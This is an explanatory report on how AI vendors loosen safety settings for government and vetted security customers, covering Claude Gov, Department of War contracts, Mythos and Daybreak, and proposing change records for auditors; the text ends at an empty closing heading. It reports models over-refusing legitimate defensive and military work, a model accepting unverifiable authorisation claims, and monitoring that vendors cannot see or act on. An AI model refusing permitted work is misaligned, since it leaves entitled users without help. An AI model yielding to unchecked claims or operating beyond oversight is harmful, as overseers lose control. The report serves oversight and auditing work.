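# Oversight and auditing of AI systems whose safety settings are altered for particular customers

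## How an AI system's safety settings can be altered for one customer

Developers of general-purpose AI systems sometimes give a customer a version with different limits from the one they offer everyone else. For example, a public chatbot may decline to summarise a document marked as classified, while a version made for an intelligence agency will summarise it. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, says its Claude Gov models for American national security agencies "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Developers also supply such versions to large firms and to security researchers they have vetted.

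Safety settings are everything that limits an AI system's behavior or monitors its use. The base system is the version that a developer offers to customers in general. An altered system is a version with safety settings changed for a particular customer or class of customers. The vendor is the company that supplies the system, and it may not be the company that developed the model. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

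### The five layers

A vendor can alter safety settings for one customer by changing the model's training, the instructions it receives before a conversation, the filters around it, the usage policy, or the monitoring of its use. If the customer's version writes a summary that the public version refuses to write, the cause may be a change to the training, the instructions or the filters, and the output does not show which. The distinction matters to an examiner because different parties control these layers and a change to each leaves different evidence.

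| Layer | Who can change it | Time needed to reverse a change | What an examiner can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and model weights | The developer, or a customer with permission to train the model further | Short if the earlier model still exists; otherwise a new round of training and testing | A different weights file; training data and test results, if the developer kept them |
| System instructions | The vendor, or whoever builds the customer's application | Minutes | The current text; earlier versions only if someone saved them |
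| Classifiers and filters | Whoever runs the safeguards, usually the vendor or a cloud company | Minutes to hours | Configuration settings, approvals, logs of blocked requests |
| Usage policy | The vendor, or vendor and customer by contract | As long as a new agreement takes | A dated policy or a contract; nothing in the software |
| Monitoring and data retention | Whoever hosts the system | Minutes for the setting; never for the missing records | An approval, and a gap in the logs |

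These times hold only while the vendor controls the machines on which the system runs.

Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds. Developers teach a model to refuse requests the same way they teach it everything else, with examples and ratings, and they can weaken that refusal with further training, called fine-tuning. The weights contain no separate entry for classified documents that an engineer could switch off. An examiner can compare two weights files to see whether they differ, but not to learn how the two models behave. To learn that, the examiner needs to run the same test on the base system and the altered system (a comparative test).

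A model uses the same weights for every subject, so fine-tuning it on one can unintentionally change its behaviour on others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found such a change after training a model only to write insecure code. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that training a model to stop refusing harmless requests can also make it less likely to refuse harmful ones. The direction of the change is hard to predict, since *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can worsen or improve a model's safety scores, depending on the test.

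System instructions are text that the vendor or the customer places before the user's first message. Either might use them to tell the model that its users are cleared analysts and that a classification marking is no reason to decline a request. System instructions do not change the model's weights, and they work only to the extent that the model has been trained to follow them. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, under a framework that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the chain of command. A customer's instruction can therefore override a default but not a rule that OpenAI has ranked higher. Users do not normally see system instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, commits the company to transparency when it significantly adapts that behaviour through system messages in products it sells directly to consumers,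 such as ChatGPT. That commitment does not cover a version supplied to an agency.

The safety stack is the set of technical safeguards around a model, made up of classifiers, filters and monitoring. A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers so that the vendor can block or review some of them. On Azure, every customer can set the severity at which the filters act. Turning the filters partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval, which is available only to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, according to Microsoft's *Limited access*. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* also lists an "annotate only" option, which requires approval too. Under this option, the classifier still labels content but the filter blocks none of it. This is more useful to an examiner than turning the filter off, because the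 labels are still produced and can be kept.

Filters are also easier to undo than training. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, counted blank responses separately from refusals because they presumed the blanks came from safeguards outside the model, which a vendor could easily remove for a military customer.

The usage policy is the vendor's written rules on what customers may use the system for. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) explains that the company will agree different restrictions with a government customer if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Such an agreement does not change the model's weights, instructions or filters, so the model may still refuse to analyse foreign intelligence for an agency that has just been given permission to use it that way. Prohibiting a use in the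 policy does not make the model refuse it, either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy that governed Claude's use at the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that other laboratories reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, whereas OpenAI kept control of its own safety stack. OpenAI competes with those laboratories for the same contracts and offers no evidence for its claim about them, but its underlying point is sound, because a contract term restrains a customer only if somebody can find out that the customer has broken it.

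Changes to a public policy are well documented. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), for example, summarised the coming changes and gave 15 September 2025 as their effective date. A private exception for one customer may be recorded only in a contract held by the two parties.

The fifth layer, monitoring and data retention, does not affect the model's answers. Vendors commonly store prompts and answers for a time and search them for signs of abuse. Once Microsoft approves a customer's request to modify this, it stores no prompts or answers from that subscription, according to its *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* warns that detection "may be less accurate" when no human reviews what the software flags. Microsoft can turn storage back on, but it cannot recover the conversations it did not store. Monitoring can also continue in a form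 the vendor cannot use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a safeguard on the models the Department of War used assigned risk scores to prompts, but that Anthropic could not see the scores and the safeguard could not intervene.

### Where the system runs

Which of these layers the vendor can still access after delivery depends on who hosts the system. In the simplest arrangement, the vendor hosts it and the customer connects to it. The vendor can then replace a model, tighten a filter or restore an instruction without the customer having to install anything, and it can read the logs unless it has agreed not to. OpenAI says its deployment for the Department of War is cloud-only, with a safety stack that OpenAI runs and classifiers that it can update. The company says this lets it independently verify that the department respects the agreed limits. Such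 verification would depend on OpenAI seeing enough of the traffic in a classified environment to notice a breach.

A second arrangement puts the system in the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) offered US agencies a version to run in their own Azure commercial or government cloud, where they could manage security and privacy while OpenAI's usage policies still applied. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that two of the company's models were available through Amazon's cloud for government and through Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence community. The cloud provider becomes an intermediary between vendor and customer, and may hold logs or controls that neither of them has.

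A vendor may have very little visibility into a system, or control over it, once it runs in an environment the customer controls. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, though the Pentagon can test them beforehand. Anthropic stated in a declaration, described in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), that updates need approval from both the government and its cloud provider.

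Isolated machines have no connection to outside networks. The customer holds a working copy of the model on its own hardware, which may be a server in a secure building or an edge device (a computer built into equipment in the field). If the vendor discovers a fault, it can only send a corrected version and ask the customer to install it. Filters are only as current as the last delivery. An examiner has to go to the machine or rely on what the customer exports from it.

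### Why customers ask for alterations

The most common complaint is the false refusal, in which a system declines a request that the customer is entitled to make. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentions that the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered refusals in 2025 because it was using the general commercial version of Claude.

Researchers have measured how often models refuse legitimate requests in two fields, cyber defence and military work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague or generic help as refusal. They refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker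 finds them. They also refused 21.8% of prompts that stated the user's authority to do the work, compared with 11.6% of the rest. This partly explains why customers turn to the vendor. A model can't check a user's claim to have permission, so the permission has to reach the system some other way.

FitzGerald and colleagues put 221 questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models, whose outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8% to 98.2%. The veterans had picked questions likely to draw a refusal, so these rates do not represent a soldier's everyday use, and the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. On questions drawn from military doctrine, *ARMOR 2025* (2026) found refusal rates near zero for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, then two leading commercial models. DeepSeek R1, which answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model, refused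 questions in nine of the doctrinal categories. False refusals do occur, but how often depends heavily on the model and the questions, and a customer who cites them should be able to produce examples from its own work.

A developer may also alter a model for a customer to make it better at specialist work. Anthropic says its national security models are meant, among other things, to have a better command of languages and dialects that matter to the agencies and to interpret cybersecurity data better. These improvements need not loosen any limit, but they may involve retraining, which can have side effects.

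Some customers ask for secrecy. Microsoft acknowledges that a customer may not want, or may not have the legal right, to let the company process its data to look for abuse. Armed forces also want assurance that no supplier can switch off or change a system during an operation. The US government at first accused Anthropic of keeping a back door that would let it do this, but had backed away from that claim by the time the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled. The court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no such back door.

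These reasons call for changes at different layers. A customer worried about secrecy needs a different retention setting but does not need a model that refuses less. A customer with too many false refusals may need only a new filter threshold. An examiner who knows the stated reason can compare it with the layers the vendor changed and ask about any change the reason does not explain.

### Why an altered system is harder to oversee

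An evaluation measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Both definitions follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent scrutiny of the leading developers. Monitoring is the continuing observation of a system in use. Oversight is the whole arrangement, in which someone has the authority to approve an alteration, demand an evaluation or audit, act on the results of monitoring, and have the system corrected or withdrawn.

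A base system is easier to examine, partly because so many people use it. Academics, journalists and hobbyists constantly probe public chatbots and publish the failures they find. An altered system may have only a few hundred users, all bound to secrecy, and an external examiner (a person or body independent of vendor and customer) cannot just open an account. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the supply of systems with fewer guardrails to selected customers as one reason that tests of public products can reveal only a limited amount.

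The terms are often confidential too. OpenAI (2025) offered government customers "custom models for national security" on a limited basis without describing how they would differ from its other models. Even a published description can mislead. Anthropic's public page on exceptions, dated March 2026, gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company may allow and says malicious cyber operations are still forbidden. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy that the Department of War's platform partners had agreed to by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations. The two statements are compatible if an operation with legal authority does not count as malicious, but nobody could have worked out the actual terms from the public page.

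Most published safety documents describe the base system, which creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic wrote its constitution, which sets out how it wants Claude to behave, for its "mainline, general-access" models, and says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. The company also states that its national security models went through the same safety testing as its other models, but its announcement gives no results. Identical tests can produce different scores on a model that has had different training. Before relying on any published score, an examiner has to establish which weights, instructions and filters the testers used.

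## Recording what was changed: the publicly known cases

An examiner needs a change record to find out which weights, instructions and filters a test covered. This document states what the vendor altered, for whom and why, who approved the change, what tests were run and how long the change applies. None of the vendors discussed below appears to have published one for an altered system. The information is scattered across announcements, help pages, court filings and press reports, which in some cases together disclose much more than the vendor first announced.

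### What the record should contain

A usable change record has ten fields:

- Base version: the exact version the vendor started from, so that an examiner can find the tests that apply to it.
- Layer changed: training, system instructions, filters, usage policy or monitoring. If the vendor changed several, each needs its own entry.
- Exact change: the old setting and the new one, such as a filter threshold, a policy clause or a description of the training data. "Fewer refusals" is too vague.
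- Customer and purpose: the unit that will use the system, and the work it could not do with the base system.
- Approver: the people at the vendor and at the customer who accepted the change, with the date.
- Tests run: results for the altered system itself, next to results for the base system.
- Safeguards kept: the limits and monitoring that still apply.
- Hosting: whose machines run the system, and who can see or change it there.
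- Expiry date: the day on which the change lapses unless somebody renews it.
- Inspection: who may read the record and examine the system, including anyone independent of vendor and customer.

A vendor should open a new record each time it replaces the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it completely. A product name such as Claude Gov can therefore refer to several successive models, and a test result for one may not hold for the next.

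The sources for the cases below are not equally reliable. A contract clause quoted verbatim shows what the parties agreed on that point, though other clauses may qualify it. A company's description of its own product may be accurate, but the company chose what to include. Press reports of a contract often rely on anonymous sources. The court's August 2026 ruling in Anthropic's suit against the Department of War sets out undisputed facts, which carry more weight than a company's announcement because the government had a reason to contest them. Much of the ruling's information about Claude Gov, however, comes from evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut, rather than from an inspection of the system.

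### Claude Gov and Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic announced Claude Gov on 5 June 2025 and said that agencies were already using it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of War had been using it since March through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

The announcement mentioned one loosened limit, fewer refusals with classified material. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit in March 2026, states that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. It also describes a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks, which confirms that the company changed the training.

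The court's ruling then showed differences in two more layers, monitoring and the usage policy. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene in real time, while Claude Gov has only the monitor whose risk scores Anthropic cannot see. The policy for the department's work permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In a little over a year, the number of layers publicly known to have been changed rose from one to three, and most of the new detail came from the lawsuit.

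The policy for the department has always kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which are at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic stated in its complaint that it had never tested Claude for either use. This lack of testing belongs in a change record too, because a customer may otherwise assume that the vendor forbade a use after testing it and finding a problem.

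Anthropic says only that Claude Gov had the same testing as its other models. A model trained to refuse less should score differently on at least some tests of refusal, and Anthropic does not explain how it judged the difference. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and outside cloud providers run a second set of tests before they approve each new Claude model for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests, and neither set of results is public.

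Developers usually publish such results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. No system card for Claude Gov appears to be public. Anthropic (2025) issued a card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, shortly before the announcement, but its abstract does not mention a government version. The company's September 2026 card for its newest models has no section on one either.

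The department's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. These approvals cover the security of the company and of a cloud service, not whether a model may refuse fewer requests. Anthropic has not said who approved the reduction in refusals.

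The list of customers also changed. The announcement limited Claude Gov to people working in classified environments. The court found that two months later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced an agreement to deliver it to all three branches, including civilian agencies. The ruling does not specify whether those customers would get the same models. The agency later ended its contract with Anthropic.

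Anthropic's contractual exceptions are a separate alteration that affects only the usage policy. Anthropic first described them when it made two Claude 3 models available through Amazon's government services. The exceptions allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military activity. Anthropic's later page, dated 16 March 2026, adds domestic surveillance to the uses named as forbidden. Both pages restrict the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a category in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets stricter safeguards for more dangerous models.

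Neither page names an agency, although the later one lists the criteria for choosing them. Anthropic's complaint mentions a government addendum to the usage policy, which would show the actual wording, but the company does not appear to have published it. Neither case has an expiry date. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's commitment, on the earlier page, to evaluate its partnerships regularly, which sets no dates.

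### The Department of War's agreements with OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026 and published an account of it the next day, including some of the contract text. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. This is a form of "any lawful use", a contract term that lets a government use a system for any legal purpose, regardless of the vendor's usage policy. The published text also prohibits using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

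On 2 March OpenAI added a clause under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Another sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement, but the company did not publish a clause to that effect.

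The technical arrangements are OpenAI's own claims. The company promises that hosting will be cloud-only, that it will keep full discretion over its safety stack, that cleared engineers will help the government, and that cleared safety researchers will be involved. It also says it is not supplying models with their "guardrails off" or without safety training, but it does not say that the department gets the same system as the public. OpenAI writes that it would not remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, but it does not list those safeguards or name the model.

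OpenAI also says that later changes to the law would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. The published clauses only partly support this. They cite one department directive by date (25 January 2023), but other passages refer only to "applicable law", which could include laws passed later. A clause elsewhere in the contract may settle the point.

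The court's findings partly support OpenAI's claim that rival laboratories reduced their guardrails, because Anthropic's Claude Gov lacks safeguards that can intervene, but they are not evidence about any other laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was just as dismissive of OpenAI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that the news site The Information published. An outsider would need the settings of both systems to decide between the two competitors, and neither company has published them.

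The public evidence about Google's agreement consists mostly of press reports. In April 2026 The Information, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Google had agreed to let the department use its AI for classified work and "any lawful government purpose". Reuters relayed the report in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, but said it could not verify the claims. As reported, the contract requires Google to help adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. The contract also gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

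Some of this has further support. A Google spokesperson told The Information that the agreement amended an existing contract. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* had its own source for the "all lawful use" term, but relied on The Information for the duty to adjust filters. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's Gemini models, posted that Google commits to modifying safety filters at the government's request. He said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, but his post does not establish whether he had read the contract.

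The duty to adjust filters would make Google's agreement a different kind of agreement, because an "any lawful use" term alone leaves the filters in place. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, who interpreted Google's terms as requiring the company to remove a technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Bullock saw no such language in OpenAI's contract, but he cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of it and that other parts might undermine the company's assurances. No report so far shows that the government has asked Google to change a setting, or that Google has changed one.

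### Whether other companies have disclosed similar terms

Nolan reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to contract terms similar to those of Google and OpenAI. Her article quotes no text from their contracts and does not make clear whether the similar terms include the duty to adjust filters as well as the provision for any lawful use. The Jerusalem Post also lists xAI among the companies with agreements for classified use. No clause from the four companies' agreements appears to be public. Microsoft has published conditions for changing filters on Azure, but these describe a procedure open to many customers, not its agreement with the department.

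Broadly similar terms on permitted uses would not be surprising. According to Anthropic's complaint, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department in a January 2026 memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. An examiner can therefore expect the term in a recent contract with the department. The memorandum does not show whether a vendor left its filters alone, loosened them or agreed to loosen them later.

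### Mythos and Fable: one model with different safeguards

Anthropic has documented its trusted access versions far better than its government ones. Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted customers fewer restrictions in a sensitive field. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It described the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the system notifies the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

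Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states more precisely that the two share "identical model weights". This gives the base version and the layer changed, the two fields an examiner needs first. It also simplifies testing, because if the instructions are identical too, any consistent gap between the two configurations on the same task must come from the safeguards. Anthropic ran offensive cyber tasks on Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block requests outright, and reported that the model made no progress. The tests did not include attempts to get round the classifiers.

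Model names do not reliably show which safeguards have been removed. In its June announcement, Anthropic used "Mythos 5" for the model without its cyber safeguards. It also promised biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones in place, and called that version "Fable 5" in one passage and "Mythos 5" in another. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relaxed the life sciences safeguards first and said the cyber ones would follow "in the near future". Two customers with "Mythos access" may therefore have different systems, so a change record has to list each safeguard separately.

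The September card also has two descriptions of Mythos 5.1. The introduction describes a configuration that relaxes "certain" safeguards for vetted customers, but the passage on evaluation methods describes one with no safeguards. If the second description is literally true of the tests, Anthropic tested a looser system than the one its customers receive. That is a cautious way to measure dangerous capabilities, but it does not show how well the remaining safeguards work. Anthropic says that each section of the card names the configuration tested, but this helps only if the name always refers to the same configuration.

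Some results matter particularly for trusted access. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 model accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Mythos 5.1 also gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, although the safety instructions on Anthropic's own chat site improved its answers. A vetted customer who builds an application may write different instructions, so the record should state whether Anthropic's are present.

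Vetting applies only to direct access to Mythos 5.1. The model also powers Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, so these customers get the relaxed configuration inside a product with a narrower purpose. The change record for such a product should describe the limits the product adds.

Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, and log each time a person read it. Outside organisations tested the models, among them the research group METR for version 5.1, though Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June, which covers the earlier pair, has a dated changelog. In an entry from two days after release, Anthropic notes that a previous version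 of the card described an initial form of one set of safeguards. Readers can see that the description changed and when, which is more than the public can learn about any of the government systems.

### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI's programme alters different layers for different customers. In May 2026, according to CyberScoop, it had three levels of access to GPT-5.5: the standard model, the same model with Trusted Access for Cyber for defensive work such as analysing malware, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview for specialised work under controlled conditions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the company was introducing GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders and expanding Daybreak, the programme that gives them access.

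OpenAI's Daybreak security project has two tiers. Blue customers use general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Red customers can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained further for tasks such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and developing exploit chains, which combine several weaknesses in one attack. This model is also less likely to refuse requests. An examiner assessing the Blue tier could start from OpenAI's published results for Sol, but the Red tier needs its own results because its model was trained differently.

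A customer can also turn the alteration on and off. OpenAI says that approved users of Codex, its coding application, can switch on reduced refusals for a request. For one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, developers have to name the programme in the request, or the standard safeguards apply. An auditor would therefore need a log of requests, as well as a list of approved customers, to tell when the looser settings were used.

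OpenAI says that its usage policies, access controls and other safeguards still apply. One version of its help page restricts the work to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. The help pages carry relative dates such as "Updated: 2 days ago", and two versions describe the relation between Daybreak and Trusted Access differently. An outsider would need to have saved a copy to know which terms applied on a given day.

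Approval can also cover work that the approved customer does for its own clients. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare as new partners, which OpenAI says will use the models to protect their own customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says the safeguards on such work can include identity verification, depending on the job. The record for a partner should therefore identify each engagement and the client who authorised it.

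### The records filled in

In the tables, "contract" means text that a party to the contract has published, "court" means a finding in the August 2026 ruling, "company" means a vendor's own statement, and "press" means a news report. "Blank" means the documents and reports described above do not contain the information.

| Field | Claude Gov | Anthropic's exceptions for governments | OpenAI and the Department of War | Google and the Department of War |
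|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | Blank | Company: models at AI Safety Level 2 | Blank | Press: Gemini. Version blank |
| Layer changed | Company: training. Court: monitoring, usage policy | Company: usage policy | Contract: permitted uses. Other layers blank | Press: permitted uses, and filters on request |
| Exact change | Company: fewer refusals on classified and military work. Amount blank | Company: foreign intelligence analysis allowed. Full wording blank | Contract: all lawful purposes, with limits. Filter settings blank | Press: duty to help adjust settings. Any actual adjustment blank |
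| Customer and purpose | Company: national security agencies, for planning and intelligence work | Company: selected agencies. Names blank | Company: the department's classified work, excluding its intelligence agencies | Press: the department's classified work |
| Approver | Court: the department, for operational use. At Anthropic, blank | Company: Anthropic. Person blank | Blank | Press: the government makes requests. At Google, blank |
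| Tests run | Company: same as other Claude models. Court: more by the department and cloud providers. Results blank | Company: a check that the model suits the use. Results blank | Blank | Blank |
| Safeguards kept | Court: risk scores, two prohibited uses | Company: all other use restrictions | Company: OpenAI's safety stack. Settings blank | Press: agreed wording on surveillance and weapons |
| Hosting | Court: partners' platforms | Blank | Company: cloud only | Press: classified networks. Operator blank |
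| Expiry date | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Who may inspect | Court: the department and cloud providers, before use. Others blank | Blank | Company: cleared OpenAI staff. Others blank | Blank |

| Field | Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | Company: same weights as Fable 5.1 | Press: GPT-5.6 Sol, among others |
| Layer changed | Company: safeguards around the model | Press: safeguards (Blue), training as well (Red) |
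| Exact change | Company: life sciences safeguards relaxed, cyber to follow. Thresholds blank | Company: reduced refusals. Thresholds blank |
| Customer and purpose | Company: vetted people and organisations. Most names blank | Company: approved security teams. Press: six named partners |
| Approver | Company: Anthropic's verification programmes. Person blank | Company: OpenAI. Person blank |
| Tests run | Company: detailed results in the system card | Blank |
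| Safeguards kept | Company: safeguards in other fields, 30-day retention | Company: usage policies, access controls, other safeguards |
| Hosting | Company: Anthropic and other companies' platforms | Company: OpenAI's own services |
| Expiry date | Blank | Blank |
| Who may inspect | Company: outside testers chosen by Anthropic. Later access blank | Blank |

### What the blanks prevent an outsider from judging

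The Department of War and its vendors may hold complete but unpublished records, and secrecy about a military filter setting can be legitimate. However, outsiders cannot tell a secret entry from one that nobody wrote. Vendors could remove much of this doubt by publishing the list of fields and marking each one as completed, withheld or not done, which need not reveal anything about an operation.

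The missing base version is the most serious omission, because without it outsiders cannot match the altered system to any published test. They also cannot check whether Anthropic is following its own rule that the exceptions page covers only models at AI Safety Level 2. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the Level 2 standard and Claude Opus 4 under the stricter Level 3. A government model could therefore fall within the published policy if it was built on Sonnet 4, but apparently not if it was built on Opus 4. The department was already using Claude Gov two months before either release, so the first version probably had an older base, but later versions could have been built on either model.

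Outsiders cannot tell whether a change repaired a fault or removed a limit unless they know exactly what was changed. "Refuse less" could fairly describe a model that no longer rejects documents just because they carry a classification stamp, or one that will help plan a strike. Comparing the refusal rates of the original and altered models on the same prompts, sorted by subject, would show the difference. An agency could publish the rates and keep the prompts secret.

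The gaps also weaken comparisons between companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. His reading is reasonable, but it compares clauses that OpenAI selected with clauses that a source gave to a reporter. Contract terms alone also cannot show which agency has the less restricted system. Google may never have received a request to change its filters, and OpenAI may have used its full discretion over the safety stack to loosen it.

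No case has a public expiry date. An alteration made for one urgent task could therefore continue after the task ends, and outsiders would not know when to ask whether anyone had reviewed it. The public documents also don't name the person who approved the alteration in any of these cases. If an altered system causes harm, investigators will want to know who accepted the risk and what test results that person had seen.

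## Deciding which customers may have an altered system

Someone has to decide whether a customer should have fewer restrictions than everyone else for particular work. The decision covers the request, proof of the customer's identity and authority, the need for the change, the smallest change that meets it, independent review, and the terms on which permission ends. The fullest published rules on these points come from trusted access programmes for cybersecurity and biology.

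### Who is asking, and on what authority

A request should come from someone who can commit the customer to the terms. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which relaxes Claude's cyber safeguards for approved security professionals, each organisation submits one application through an owner or administrator of its account. OpenAI lets individuals start an enterprise application for Daybreak, but an administrator must approve and submit it.

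As proof of identity, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. The other evidence it asks for depends on the tier, according to the company's rules of 6 October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
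| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity, a description of the work | Proof of competence, such as an accreditation or certified staff | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the tier below does not allow |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. For security controls such as background checks, it asks for the organisation's own declaration.

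Even a competent team may have no right to attack a given target, so Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. Anthropic checks the team once and then relies on the team's word for each test.

Biology programmes examine the institution more closely. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The form also covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person to oversee access. These questions are sensible because a respectable institution can still employ someone dangerous. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also considers biosafety controls, and the models still block answers associated with weapons for approved institutions.

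Anthropic is developing its biology programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants, but its announcement gives no criteria for choosing them. IntuitionLabs describes the programme as invite-only.

### The need and the smallest change

The applicant should be able to show work that the base system refuses to do. Anthropic applies this test most clearly at the top tier, where applicants must list the activities they cannot carry out with Red Team Access. For Defense Access, a description of the team's work is enough. With little extra effort, an approver could also ask for a dozen refused requests, with sensitive details removed. The vendor would then rerun them on the current base system, which may now accept some that it refused when the customer last tried.

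Two October editions of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) differ in how closely they match customers' access to their needs. The earlier edition said Anthropic would place each applicant at the highest tier that its information supported, so a customer could receive more access than it needed. In the 6 October edition, applicants choose a tier, and Anthropic advises administrators to reserve Specialized Access for the small group whose work is still blocked at the tier below. An organisation that qualifies only for a lower tier receives that one while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application.

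Both vendors also restrict what an approval covers. Anthropic's programme leaves the biology safeguards in place. OpenAI requires a separate approval for its GPT-6 Cyber model, even for organisations that already have Daybreak Red.

Neither company lets an approved customer freely pass on its access. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm offers its clients, and does not yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI restricts ordinary Daybreak access to internal work and sends firms with outside customers to a partner programme. Without such rules, approving one company could give thousands of unvetted people access to the altered system.

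### When permission ends

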